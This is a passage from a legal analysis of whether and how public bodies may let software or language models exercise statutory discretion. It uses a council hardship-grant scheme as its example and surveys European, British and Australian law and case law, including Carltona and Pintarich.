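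One of their examples shows how a balance can emerge that nobody chose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of principles for training them. It explained that the model drew one principle at random from the list each time it criticised its own answer or compared two answers. Neither the list nor the random draw settled which principle should prevail when two conflict, but the trained model still has to strike some balance when a user's question raises such a conflict.

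In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) write that AI both augments and replaces human discretion in public bodies. They define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and call it "artificial discretion" when a machine carries them out. They expect artificial discretion to cost less, handle more cases and improve the quality of some decisions, but they have serious concerns about its fairness, its political feasibility and whether managers can control it.

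Their definition suits a manager deciding which tasks to automate, but it is too broad for a lawyer because it includes chess programs, which make nontrivial decisions without any legal authority. A lawyer needs to know what the statute left open and who or what decided it. British Columbia's moose lottery, for example, does not decide anything that the law left to judgement.

The hardship statute left open how to balance the three factors. If councillors understood and adopted the points table or the varying-weight formula, they set that balance themselves, and the software only does the arithmetic. If they left the balance to a language model, then on the functional view the model exercises discretion, unless an official considers the case afresh. McCann would not call this discretion, but could hardly deny that the model had set the balance.

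### From front-line staff to system designers

When a formula settles the balance, the discretion has moved to the people who wrote it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this move in the Dutch student grant system. Officials there once had enormous leeway. They sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

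Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, they did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. A 1986 Act then set out in great detail how to assess students' applications, and the computer made the decisions alone. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected.

Bovens and Zouridis regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the new equivalents of front-line officials. They have to define vague terms and turn legal text into algorithms, and their choices can determine who gets what. An administrative court rejected the student-grant designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Italian administrative courts have likewise placed discretion at the design stage.

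Bovens and Zouridis also observe that a law with an if/then structure is much easier to automate than one that only lists the interests an official must weigh. The hardship statute only lists interests, so a programmer given just its text would have to invent the weights before writing any code, and would be making policy on the council's behalf.

Later research by two of the same scholars found that designers had even more freedom. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Both systems had been added to over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, so it was almost impossible to find out what choices the designers had made.

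At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed new applications to management. They had no formal decision-making power, but in practice they steered much of the software's development. Zouridis and colleagues stress that legal authority had not moved, since ministers and senior managers still had to approve each proposal. A court would therefore identify the same responsible body as before, although the people who had thought about the choice might work elsewhere.

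Front-line discretion does not always disappear. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in such organisations kept some room for interpretation and that computers hid this discretion without shifting it. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2023), a study of 549 Dutch inspectors, found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had. Automation also changed how they enforced the rules, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain that change. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) argues that AI redistributes discretion among institutional levels, professional roles and dealings with citizens, rather than simply restricting it. An auditor of the hardship scheme should therefore examine both who chose the weights and how clerks score illness.

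Language models shift discretion a step further, because the system's designers do not set the weights either. Zouridis and colleagues predicted in 2020 that AI would replace the software engineers and data analysts to whom discretion had passed. Something like this has happened to the choice of weights where a model sets them case by case.

### Discretion that rests on correlations

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, asks which kinds of discretionary decision a public body could safely give to software. The main example is a local health authority that inspects fruit sellers. It cannot visit every shop each week, so an official has to choose which to inspect, and might go by a hunch, experience or a seller's past record. This choice is discretionary but consists largely of spotting patterns, and Covilla would let software make it with no human involved.

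If the inspectors find rotten fruit, the authority has to choose between closing the shop, fining the owner and publicising the matter in the local newspaper. Covilla would not let software make this decision alone, because a penalty may affect the owner's rights. The proposal also excludes decisions that could undermine important policy goals or that require causal reasoning about the particular context. In public procurement, software could help officials set the criteria for awarding a contract by drawing on earlier ones. Officials would still decide what to buy and how much.

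Covilla answers the charge that algorithms fetter discretion by arguing that public bodies may sometimes bind themselves in advance through internal criteria, and that an algorithm authorised by the responsible official has a similar effect. Covilla adds that machine-learning systems can update themselves, much as people learn from experience. Neither reply fully meets the objection, because authorising the criteria does not show that the authority will listen to a request for an exception, and a later update does not help someone who has already been refused. The replies work better for inspections, where a shopkeeper normally has no say in who is inspected next.

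Even there, correlations can cause trouble. If inspectors have mostly visited one district, most recorded violations will come from it, and the software may keep sending inspectors back. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) accepts that AI could in theory reduce inconsistent decisions by junior officials, but warns that its opacity and nonintuitive correlations threaten core values of administrative law. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* objects that tools which govern through statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases. A terminally ill applicant with a modest income may be such a case.

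Under Covilla's proposal, software could perhaps help score hardship grant applications by estimating from medical records how severe an illness is, since that is a technical assessment based on patterns. The proposal does not extend to setting the weights, because how much severe illness should count against low need is a question of policy.

### Two questions and the duties that depend on them

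Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask two questions separately. The first is whether the machine has the virtue of judgement, meaning that it can reason about a case with an open mind and stand behind the result. McCann says it cannot. The second is whether the machine settles something the law left open, and the functional view shows that it can. Both answers may be correct, and different legal duties depend on each.

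| Legal duty | Question it depends on | What the council must do if it uses a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Have legal authority for whoever or whatever decides | Does the machine settle what the law left open? | Find a power to let the model decide, or have an official decide |
| Consider the statutory factors and no irrelevant ones | Does the machine settle what the law left open? | Test how the result responds to each factor |
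| Avoid arbitrary decisions | Does the machine settle what the law left open? | Make sure that chance does not decide borderline cases |
| Give reasons, where the law requires them | Does the machine settle what the law left open? | Find out which balance produced the result |
| Keep an open mind and avoid fettering | Who has the virtue of judgement? | Have someone who will consider departing from the result |
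| Act in good faith | Who has the virtue of judgement? | Have someone who can answer for the decision |

McCann recognises that software could satisfy some of these duties by design. It would reach a decision, could take account of the statutory factors, and could not act in bad faith. But being unable to act in bad faith is not the same as acting in good faith. For the last two duties in the table, the machine's lack of judgement is harmless if an official supplies the judgement, but otherwise it is a serious problem.

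The safeguards in British data protection law depend instead on human involvement. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026 people have had safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can obtain information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply where a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. The applicant must then rely on other law, including the official's duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, known as the Tameside duty. Only a person can perform that duty, so it depends on the official's judgement, however good the model's recommendation.

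McCann concludes that a machine cannot have discretion, but also says that a public body generally needs statutory authority to hand a decision to an algorithm. If the model alone settled how much an applicant's illness counted, the council did not settle it, and its lawyers have to find a power that allowed this. They would still need that power if the council argued that it cannot have delegated its discretion to a machine.

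## Checking for a statute or ruling on automated discretion

Before they argue from general principles, the council's lawyers should check whether their own legislature or courts have already dealt with automated discretion. Several European countries have, and their tests differ. In Germany, whether a decision may be automated depends mainly on whether the statute leaves any discretion. In Finland, it depends mainly on whether anything in the particular case needs individual consideration. French and Italian judges have been more concerned with whether the authority settled the rules beforehand. The same hardship grant could therefore be lawful to automate in one country and not in another.

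These rules mostly concern full automation, in which software issues the decision without an official considering the case first. EU data protection law further limits such decisions, especially those that use health data.

### Germany: no discretion and no margin of assessment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The text is in lexmea's online edition of the Act, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.

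German lawyers distinguish discretion (*Ermessen*), which is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, from a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which is latitude in judging whether a condition is met. In Covilla's example of the fruit sellers, deciding whether fruit is "rotten" concerns the condition, and choosing between a fine and closure concerns the consequence. Covilla notes that German law widely accepts discretion over consequences but confines latitude over conditions to specific cases.

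The section dates from 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) reports that one purpose of the section was to let only the legislature choose which procedures to automate, so a council cannot give itself permission. Authorities have barely used full automation. The main examples are vehicle registration and broadcasting fee notices. The rule for broadcasting fee notices repeats both conditions (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*).

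Under the hardship statute, the council "may" make a grant, so it has discretion. On a plain reading of section 35a, the council therefore cannot use any of the three designs to automate the decision. This rules out a points table as well as a language model, because the test depends only on what the statute leaves open, regardless of how the software would decide it.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report two situations in which scholars think automation may still be lawful. In one, which they call a borderline case, an authority has bound its own discretion through internal administrative rules. The council could adopt either the points table or the varying-weight formula as such a rule, since councillors can write down and vote on either. It could not do this with a language model, because the rule would have to contain the balance between need and health. Even with such a rule, the council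 would need a legal provision permitting automation.

The other situation is where only one outcome is possible, which in practice leaves no discretion. Applicant B passes under any weights, so a lawyer might argue that the council has no real choice about B. I would not rely on that argument as long as the word "may" lets the council refuse a deserving applicant when its money runs out.

Even where full automation is lawful, an authority must take account of significant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. An official may therefore have to read some applicants' letters, such as the one from the woman raising two orphaned grandchildren.

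A German council must also check which procedural law applies to it. Tax and social welfare have their own codes, and both permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This looser rule would apply if the hardship grant were a social benefit, although the need to balance three factors might itself be a reason to involve an official. Seven states, including North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse, have copied section 35a. Bavaria has not, and its 2022 Digital Act contains none of the section's restrictions, but authorities must regularly check that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and must offer advice and hearings in non-digital form.

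A council that automates a decision without the required legal basis acts unlawfully, but the decision is not usually void. The breach counts as an error of form and may be irrelevant. The breach is more serious if the decision called for discretion. Because nobody exercised that discretion, the decision also has a flaw of substance and may be void. The council cannot repair it afterwards and has to start new proceedings.

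### Criticism of the German test

Scholars have objected that the absence of discretion is a poor guide to what software can do. Some legal terms, such as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's example of a "prevailing public interest", are very hard to program even though they have only one correct application in each case, which a court can fully review. Some writers would read section 35a as excluding such cases from automation too, but the legislative history does not support this reading. Covilla reports the opposite complaint, that the section rules out automating discretionary decisions even where automation could help to analyse complicated facts.

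Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, make the more basic objection that it is almost impossible to separate genuine discretion from the other ways legal language is open. They call it an "illusion" that public law can cut discretion out and leave only decisions nobody could doubt. In most cases, somebody has programmed interpretations and discretionary choices into the software. They would prefer legislation to specify in some detail what a system may do, and authorities to give detailed reasons for each decision.

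The designers of the Dutch student grant system had to interpret the statute, even though it was very detailed. Under a test like Germany's, their choices could go unnoticed, because the statute appeared to leave no discretion.

The German test still settles the clear cases, even though the line it draws is blurred in the middle. The hardship statute clearly leaves discretion, and a standard vehicle registration leaves very little. The test works reasonably well as a warning to an authority that is about to automate a statute full of the word "may". It is less useful for choosing between designs, because it doesn't distinguish a formula that councillors debated in public from a model that nobody at the council understands.

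### Reform in Germany and Austria

The most obvious recent opportunity to change section 35a was a bill to cut bureaucracy, which the German government sent to parliament in January 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) would amend the Administrative Procedure Act, chiefly on early public participation in planning, but would not change section 35a. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, requested changes on other points, such as the deletion of electronic documents after a decision has lapsed, but none to section 35a.

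Change may come through laws on particular subjects instead, because these take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act. In June 2026 the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) drafted a law on the use of AI in migration administration, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), which begins by amending the Asylum Act. A lawyer advising a German authority should therefore check the law for that authority's field before relying on the general rule.

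Austria is considering a quite different approach. Its general procedure law currently requires a human to approve every written decision, even when a computer produces thousands of them. A ministerial draft of March 2026 would allow full automation in matters that the highest competent authority has listed by regulation. According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*), discretion does not in itself rule out full automation. The notes cite legal writers who think an authority can automate its discretion if it can set out in advance, by regulation or decree, how it will exercise that discretion.

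The draft builds on a 1987 ruling by Austria's Constitutional Court, which held that the constitution does not require a decision to be traceable to a process in a particular person's mind. The authority must, however, have a determining influence on how the computer produces the decision. McCann would object that under this rule nobody has to stand behind the decision.

With a rule-based system, the authority can secure this influence by having an official approve the system, because the program fixes every result in advance. Both the points table and the varying-weight formula would qualify. This influence is harder to secure with systems that learn, because their results may be impossible to trace or predict exactly, and factors outside the statute can affect them unnoticed. Under the notes, the authority could use such a system only after a documented test phase, and only if it knows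 enough to make a well-founded forecast of the results. The system normally may not keep changing its own method. If the law changes, the authority must test the adapted system and approve it again.

A frozen language model is therefore not excluded in principle. The council could test it by changing one factor at a time, but that would probably not amount to a well-founded forecast for borderline applicants. Because the grant depends on health, the council would also need a statutory basis for processing health data.

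The bill that the government sent to the Austrian Parliament in June 2026 keeps the new section. It would permit full automation only in proceedings that begin after the authority has announced online which matters it automates. The digital rights group epicenter.works accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures. Its open letter, *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, objects that large language models work in a fundamentally different way and that the reform does not sufficiently account for this. The March notes do distinguish the two kinds of system, but would apply the same conditions to both.

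### Finland: does this case need individual consideration?

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. It came into force on 1 May, and Finnish Customs had until 31 October 2024 to make its existing automation comply.

Section 53e, published in the state's legal database Finlex (2003), lets an authority decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-specific consideration, or if an official has assessed the questions that do. In both cases, the software must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand from the applicable law. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, explains that the reform covers only rule-based automation. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it defines the rules and the operating process in advance.

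This test divides the work within a case. For the hardship grant, an official could read the medical evidence, score the applicant's health at 10 and leave the rest to the software. It is less clear whether the software may then apply the council's weights. The council might argue that once it has adopted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as a processing rule, there is nothing left to consider. I think the official must also consider how to balance the factors, because the statute requires the council to have regard to all three for each applicant. Otherwise an authority could remove the need for individual consideration by adopting a table of weights.

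The Finnish rule does suggest a practical way to divide the queue. The choice of weights does not matter for applicants like B, who score at least 6 on every factor. The council could let software approve those applicants once officials have scored them, and send everyone else to an official:

| | Need, health, compliance | Could the choice of weights change the result? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
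| Applicant A | 8, 3, 6 | Yes | Official |
| Applicant B | 9, 8, 8 | No | Software |
| Terminally ill applicant | 4, 10, 4 | Yes | Official |

Someone who scores below 6 on every factor would fail under any weights, but automatic refusals are riskier than automatic approvals, since an applicant may have circumstances that the scores leave out. The Finnish legislature also treated refusals more strictly. An authority may normally automate a decision only if the person can ask it, free of charge, to correct any part of the decision, and software may not decide that request. This requirement does not apply when the automatic decision grants what a party asked for and does not concern another party. With money for only one more grant, the council could not safely assume that approving B concerns nobody else.

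A language model that balances the factors itself does not fit section 53e, because the council has no processing rule it can present. The model could still help by drafting decisions. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) describes a procedure in which its system prepares a draft, and an officer verifies it, finalises it and makes the decision.

### France: algorithms that revise their own rules

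The French ruling came from the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the constitution. In 2018 parliament passed a data protection law that let authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it, arguing among other things that self-learning algorithms would define their own rules. In Decision 2018-765 DC, of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the law but read strict conditions into it.

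The Council reasoned that the law allowed an authority to assess a person's situation only by using rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. The authority must also keep control of the algorithm and how it develops, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the authority's control and validation.

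Taken literally, that last sentence does not cover a frozen language model, because the model's parameters stay the same after the council installs it, however many applications it reads. The model may weigh health differently for two applicants, but so does the varying-weight formula, which does not revise itself. A model that stored earlier cases and adjusted its approach to later ones would be much closer to what the Council had in mind. So would one that the vendor replaced overnight without telling the council. Strictly, the vendor would then have revised the rules, not the algorithm, but the council would not have validated the change.

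The Council's other requirements are harder for a frozen model to meet. The council's instructions define the criteria in advance, naming need, health and past compliance, but give no rule for balancing them. The council would also struggle to explain in detail how the model treated a particular applicant, since the model's displayed reasoning is unreliable. A French court that read the Council's decision as a whole would probably reject the model as a sole basis because nobody can explain its results, rather than because it teaches itself.

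The council could not decide the hardship grant solely by algorithm, even with the points table, because the 2018 law excludes this where the processing involves sensitive data, which includes data about health. If the statute's only criteria were need and past compliance, relying solely on the points table or a published formula could be lawful. The council would also have to tell applicants that it had used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. An official would have to consider any internal appeal without relying solely on the algorithm.

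### Italy: discretion belongs in the design

The leading Italian cases come from a 2015 school reform that included a large national plan to hire teachers. The education ministry used an algorithm to match teachers to posts. The algorithm sent some upper-secondary teachers to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, while colleagues ranked below them got the posts they had wanted, and nobody could explain why.

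In ruling 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, allowed the teachers' appeal. It welcomed automation for high-volume procedures that rely on data that are certain and involve no discretionary assessment. It described an algorithm as a general administrative rule that people write and a machine merely applies. Because a computer has no discretion to fill gaps, the rule must reasonably provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely. The authority must therefore exercise its discretion when it designs the tool, rather than leave it to the software.

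Later that year the same court seemed to change course. In rulings 8472/2019 and 881/2020, it saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. It instead required safeguards: people must be able to learn that an authority has used an algorithm and how it works, a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result, and the authority must prevent discrimination.

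The rulings can be reconciled. The later two include discretionary decisions among those an authority may automate, while the 2019 ruling on the hiring plan requires the authority to make the discretionary choice itself, at the design stage. Read together, they let a council automate a discretionary grant if it has first decided how to weigh the competing considerations. Self-binding rules, a borderline case in German law, would then become the normal method.

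Both the points table and the varying-weight formula can meet that standard, but adopting numbers may not be enough. The points table clearly requires the council to refuse the terminally ill applicant, but an Italian judge could still ask whether the council had foreseen such a case and dealt with it reasonably. A careful designer would test unusual combinations of scores before the council votes, and perhaps add a separate rule for terminal illness.

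The reach of the rulings is less certain. The hiring plan depended on teachers' rankings and stated preferences, so an official had little to weigh in any single case. The court spoke firmly about discretion, but its remarks did not arise from a statute like the one on hardship grants. It also said that deep learning algorithms need constant testing and refinement, so it did not reject learned systems outright.

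Lawyers from several countries have since answered a hypothetical much like these cases, in which a highly ranked teacher loses out to competitors. In *Case 3*, Zußner (2026) explains that an Austrian administrative court would have to retake the decision and give its own reasons rather than simply adopt the algorithm's result. It would have to explain the outcome of the case, but not the source code. Xixin Wang, writing on Chinese law alongside Zußner, argues that letting a private developer alone set the criteria and parameters (presumably including the weights) would unlawfully transfer public authority to a private organisation. A ministry that bought its weights from a vendor would have the same problem under the Italian principle, because the wrong people would have exercised the discretion.

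Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, took effect that October and is stricter about AI than the earlier case law. Under the Council of State's 2019 and 2020 rulings, it was arguably enough that a person could step in and reject an automated result. Under the new law, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person must make the decision and is solely responsible for it. The law uses the EU's definition of AI, which generally excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A hand-written points table or formula is therefore still governed mainly by the Council of State's rulings, while a language model, or a formula learned from past cases, may only assist an official.

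### Spain, Estonia and Latvia

Spain regulates automated administrative action in article 41 of Law 40/2015, which sets conditions and safeguards but does not mention discretion. Covilla infers from this silence that authorities may automate discretionary decisions. The government's non-binding Digital Rights Charter recommends statutory authorisation and specific safeguards before they do so. Spanish scholars disagree, and some would ban the practice. Silence in a general statute is weak evidence that the legislature considered the matter, so a cautious Spanish council would follow the Charter and look for express authority first.

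Estonia has considered amending its procedure law to let expert systems, which apply rules written by people, make discretionary decisions. Internal guidelines would list the options the algorithm could choose from. Critics said the draft was too cautious because it left out machine learning, and that it ignored situations where human judgement is essential. Applied to this report's three designs, the draft would distinguish formulas written by an authority from weights that nobody wrote, as the Italian court did.

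In July 2023 the Tallinn Administrative Court in Estonia also dealt with the choice of considerations, in a case about software that placed pupils in schools. The complaint was that the placement had followed what suited the schools, such as an even spread of pupils, instead of what suited the child. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf reports in her Estonian answer alongside Zußner that the body that orders a system is responsible for the parameters given to the algorithm. If it sets the task wrongly, the result is also wrong and must be corrected. On that reasoning, a council applying a statute meant to relieve hardship could lose if it gave past compliance most of the weight, even if its software worked perfectly.

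In Latvia, an official must sign a written decision unless a statute makes an exception, so full automation needs express permission, according to Danovskis (2025) in *The Use of Automated Decision-Making Systems by the Government in Latvia*. Parliament has rarely granted this permission. All local authorities now automate their property tax notices. These decisions involve no discretion, and the state already holds the data needed to make them.

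A legislature can make a decision suitable for automation by removing the discretion from it, as Latvia did with speed cameras. Latvian officials normally have some discretion over the amount of a fine, but when a camera records the offence and nobody stops the vehicle, the law requires the minimum. Several Latvian institutions have internal guidelines with quite detailed algorithms for setting other fines, but Danovskis believes that only a human can properly evaluate how the circumstances of a case interact. In 2024 no Latvian authority was using AI for discretionary decisions, and the government had proposed banning machine learning in administrative offence cases.

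### The hardship grant under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to the hardship statute, assuming that software issues the decision and no official considers the case first. The Austrian and Estonian rules are proposals.

| Legal system | Rule on full automation | Fixed weights | Varying-weight formula | Case-by-case weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A law must permit it, with no discretion or margin of assessment | No, unless a self-binding internal rule is enough | No, unless a self-binding internal rule is enough | No |
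| Bavaria | No express exclusion of discretion; regular checks | Possible | Possible | Possible, with controls on the AI |
| Austria (2026 bill) | The authority must have a determining influence | Yes, with a statutory basis for using health data | Yes, with a statutory basis for using health data | Only if testing makes the results predictable enough |
| Finland | Nothing needs individual consideration, or an official has already assessed it | Yes where the weights cannot change the result; otherwise doubtful | Doubtful unless an official has assessed the balance | No |
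| France | Rules set in advance and explainable; no sensitive data | No, because health is scored | No, because health is scored | No, and doubtful even without health data |
| Italy | Discretion exercised in the design; AI may only support a decision | Yes, if a person can check and reject the result | Yes, if people wrote it and a person can reject the result | No |
| Spain | Safeguards, but no mention of discretion | Probably | Probably | Unsettled |
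| Estonia (draft) | Expert systems choosing between listed alternatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latvia | A statute must waive the official's signature | Only with a specific statute | Only with a specific statute | Only with a specific statute |

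## Checking delegation where the statute is silent

If no statute or ruling deals with automation, the council's lawyers have to work from the hardship statute alone, which gives a power to the council and does not mention software. They therefore need to know whether the software takes over any of that power and, if so, whether the law on delegation allows it.

The points table and the varying-weight formula raise little difficulty over delegation, because the councillors who adopt them decide how the factors are balanced. A language model that generates a new balance for each applicant is a harder case.

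Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, recommends that anyone challenging a system that nobody can read argue that the decision was unlawfully delegated. Most grounds of judicial review require the court to find out how the authority reached its decision. Police in Durham, for example, used a tool for predicting reoffending that contained 4.2 million nested decision points, and no judge could follow a case through them. A court can rule on a claim of unlawful delegation without understanding the software, because the claim concerns whether the authority had the power to hand over the decision.

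### Britain: officials who act as the minister

If Parliament had given the hardship power to a minister instead of a council, the minister could not have read every application. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that civil servants may exercise a minister's powers, under supervision that suits the function. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego" in such cases, so the minister does not delegate anything. In constitutional terms, the official's decision is the minister's own.

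Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, concludes that the English law on delegation faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms. The doctrine took shape in the 1940s in response to the perceived needs of modern government. Its ostensible purpose was to make decision-makers keep their discretion, and so remain politically accountable for how they used it. In practice, Butler argues, it became permissive and made it easier to spread decisions widely through the administration. Courts would have to change their approach to accommodate algorithms.

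A minister can ask a civil servant why a terminally ill man got no grant, find out how much his illness counted, and expect the next such case to go differently. But the minister cannot rely on a language model's explanation, and must have its instructions changed to correct the next case. If courts treated the model as another civil servant, a doctrine that is already permissive might do little to restrain the model's use.

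Casale is more hopeful. A true delegate takes on legal responsibility for the decision, which software cannot do. Under the Carltona principle, the minister remains responsible, so the principle could apply to a machine-learning system without anyone pretending that the system is accountable. Casale proposes that courts then apply the limits they have already placed on civil servants, which concern the seriousness of the decision, the seniority of the official and the minister's oversight.

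Courts once let officials act for ministers even in matters as grave as deportation and the minimum term of a life sentence. The UK Supreme Court was stricter in *R v Adams* (2020), which concerned the internment of the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams. The statute gave the Secretary of State the power to order internment, but a more junior minister had made the order. The court did not presume that the Carltona principle applied. It concluded from the wording of the statute and the gravity of internment's consequences that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to decide personally. On this basis, Casale would let algorithms make decisions with minor consequences but restrict their use in predictive policing and in scoring people's risk of reoffending.

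The seriousness of a decision on a hardship grant is harder to judge. A payment of £2,000 is trivial compared with internment, though it may matter a great deal to someone who is dying. Judging seriousness one decision at a time also ignores scale. If a model weighs need against health for 5,000 applicants, no single grant is a major decision, but together its decisions amount to the scheme's policy on illness and could determine how up to £10 million is spent.

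The limit on seniority is even harder to apply to automated systems. In *Oladehinde*, a deportation case, the House of Lords accepted two immigration inspectors as senior enough to act for the Home Secretary, partly because they had 22 and 24 years' experience. Casale suggests that consistent output might replace experience, and that at least no minister could lawfully rely on a system so flawed that using it would be irrational. Consistency seems a weak substitute, because a model could consistently give terminal illness almost no weight.

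Oversight is the most useful of the three limits for a council or department buying software. The prison rules in *Bourgass* (2015) forbade segregating a prisoner for more than 72 hours without the Secretary of State's authority. The prison authorities claimed they could grant it themselves, but the Supreme Court held that they were not linked closely enough to the ministry. Lord Reed added that the rule could protect prisoners only if independent officials reviewed prolonged segregation. Casale infers that courts should look closely at the chain of accountability when a private company has sold the algorithm. If the vendor can replace the model without telling the department, that chain is probably broken.

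A decision may be unlawfully delegated even if an official signs it. In *Lavender*, the housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that the housing minister had not really made the decision. A minister who approved a hardship grant only when the model recommended one would be in much the same position. But Casale doubts that this rule against dictation would help where officials have considered part of the process themselves, for instance by choosing the training data.

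For those cases, Casale turns to decisions that form part of a larger one. The courts have held that an authority with a duty to house a "child in need" must itself make the series of judgements that the duty involves. By analogy, a challenger could argue that the minister's department must itself weigh the applicant's illness against her income, even if an official later approves the grant. Casale leaves the courts to decide whether these doctrines apply to algorithms at all. Until they do, a department would be safer if its own officials decided how to balance the two factors and used the model for narrower tasks.

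### Australia: a letter without a decision

The leading Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), concerned an ordinary computer template, but it is central to debates about automation because the judges disagreed about whether a decision requires thought. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed A$1,156,787.72. About A$335,000 of this was a general interest charge, which the tax commissioner had discretion to remit. Pintarich's accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to remit the whole charge.

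The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He had the legal authority to grant it, but wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve any remission above A$75,000. After discussing payment with Pintarich and the accountant, he typed some details into a template for bulk letters. A computer system then produced and sent a letter that he never read. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, which included an estimated interest charge, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last permitted day.

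The tax office later wrote that it had sent the letter in error. It still wanted most of the interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to remit only part of the charge. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to make this second decision because the letter had already remitted the charge. All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that his payment would clear the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one.

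Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit the charge requires a conclusion that somebody has reached through a mental process and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had not yet reached any conclusion about the interest. The majority took this test from *Semunigus*, an earlier case about whether a refugee tribunal had finished its work when a member signed a decision and handed it to the registry. Nobody in that case had doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the matter.

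Justice Kerr, dissenting, accepted that the test describes what decisions usually involve, but thought it might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He preferred to ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had authority over the request and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, receives a version with the wrong contents and signs it without checking. On that view, the agency could not claim that no decision had been made.

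The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this because people and automated systems increasingly share decision-making. He also pointed out that the bank had lent money relying on the letter. In October 2018 the High Court refused permission for a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success, according to a commentary from the Tax Institute (2018), an Australian professional body. Its writer found the debate intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

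*Pintarich* leaves open the possibility that a computer can make a decision. Both sides had assumed that exercising the power to remit required a decision, and the majority described what decisions "generally" involve and applied that description to one section of a tax statute. The tax office could also have argued that Celantano had made a decision so legally flawed that the office was free to make another, but it chose not to.

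The case would still worry a council whose language model sends letters with no official involved. On the majority's reasoning, a refusal might not be a decision. A court would then have nothing to set aside, but the application would still be undecided, and the applicant could ask the court to order the council to decide it. An award could be worse for her, because the council might disown it after she had spent the money.

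Fixed weights do not clearly avoid this problem. Councillors considered need and health when they adopted the points table, but that was before the applicant applied. The trial judge in *Pintarich* held that a decision-maker must consider the application and the reasons given for it. If a court required the same for hardship grants, the councillors' earlier thinking would not be enough. Under Kerr's approach, a routine letter from either system would probably count as a decision, or at least a purported one. That would protect people who rely on such letters, but it leaves open whether the council could lawfully let the system decide.

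### Statutes that adopt the computer's decision

A legislature can remove this doubt by providing that a computer's decision counts as the official's or the agency's. Kerr's example was section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. In 2018 he described such provisions as still uncommon. Daly reports in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that legislatures in Canada and the United Kingdom have also authorised automation in certain cases. Daly thinks they were concerned that, without express authority, using a computer would unlawfully delegate a statutory power.

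Daly questions how useful these provisions are, since the decision-maker must still comply with the rest of administrative law. Such a clause would make the model's refusal of the hardship grant count as the council's. The council could still lose a legal challenge if the model had left out the applicant's health, or if nobody was willing to consider an exception.

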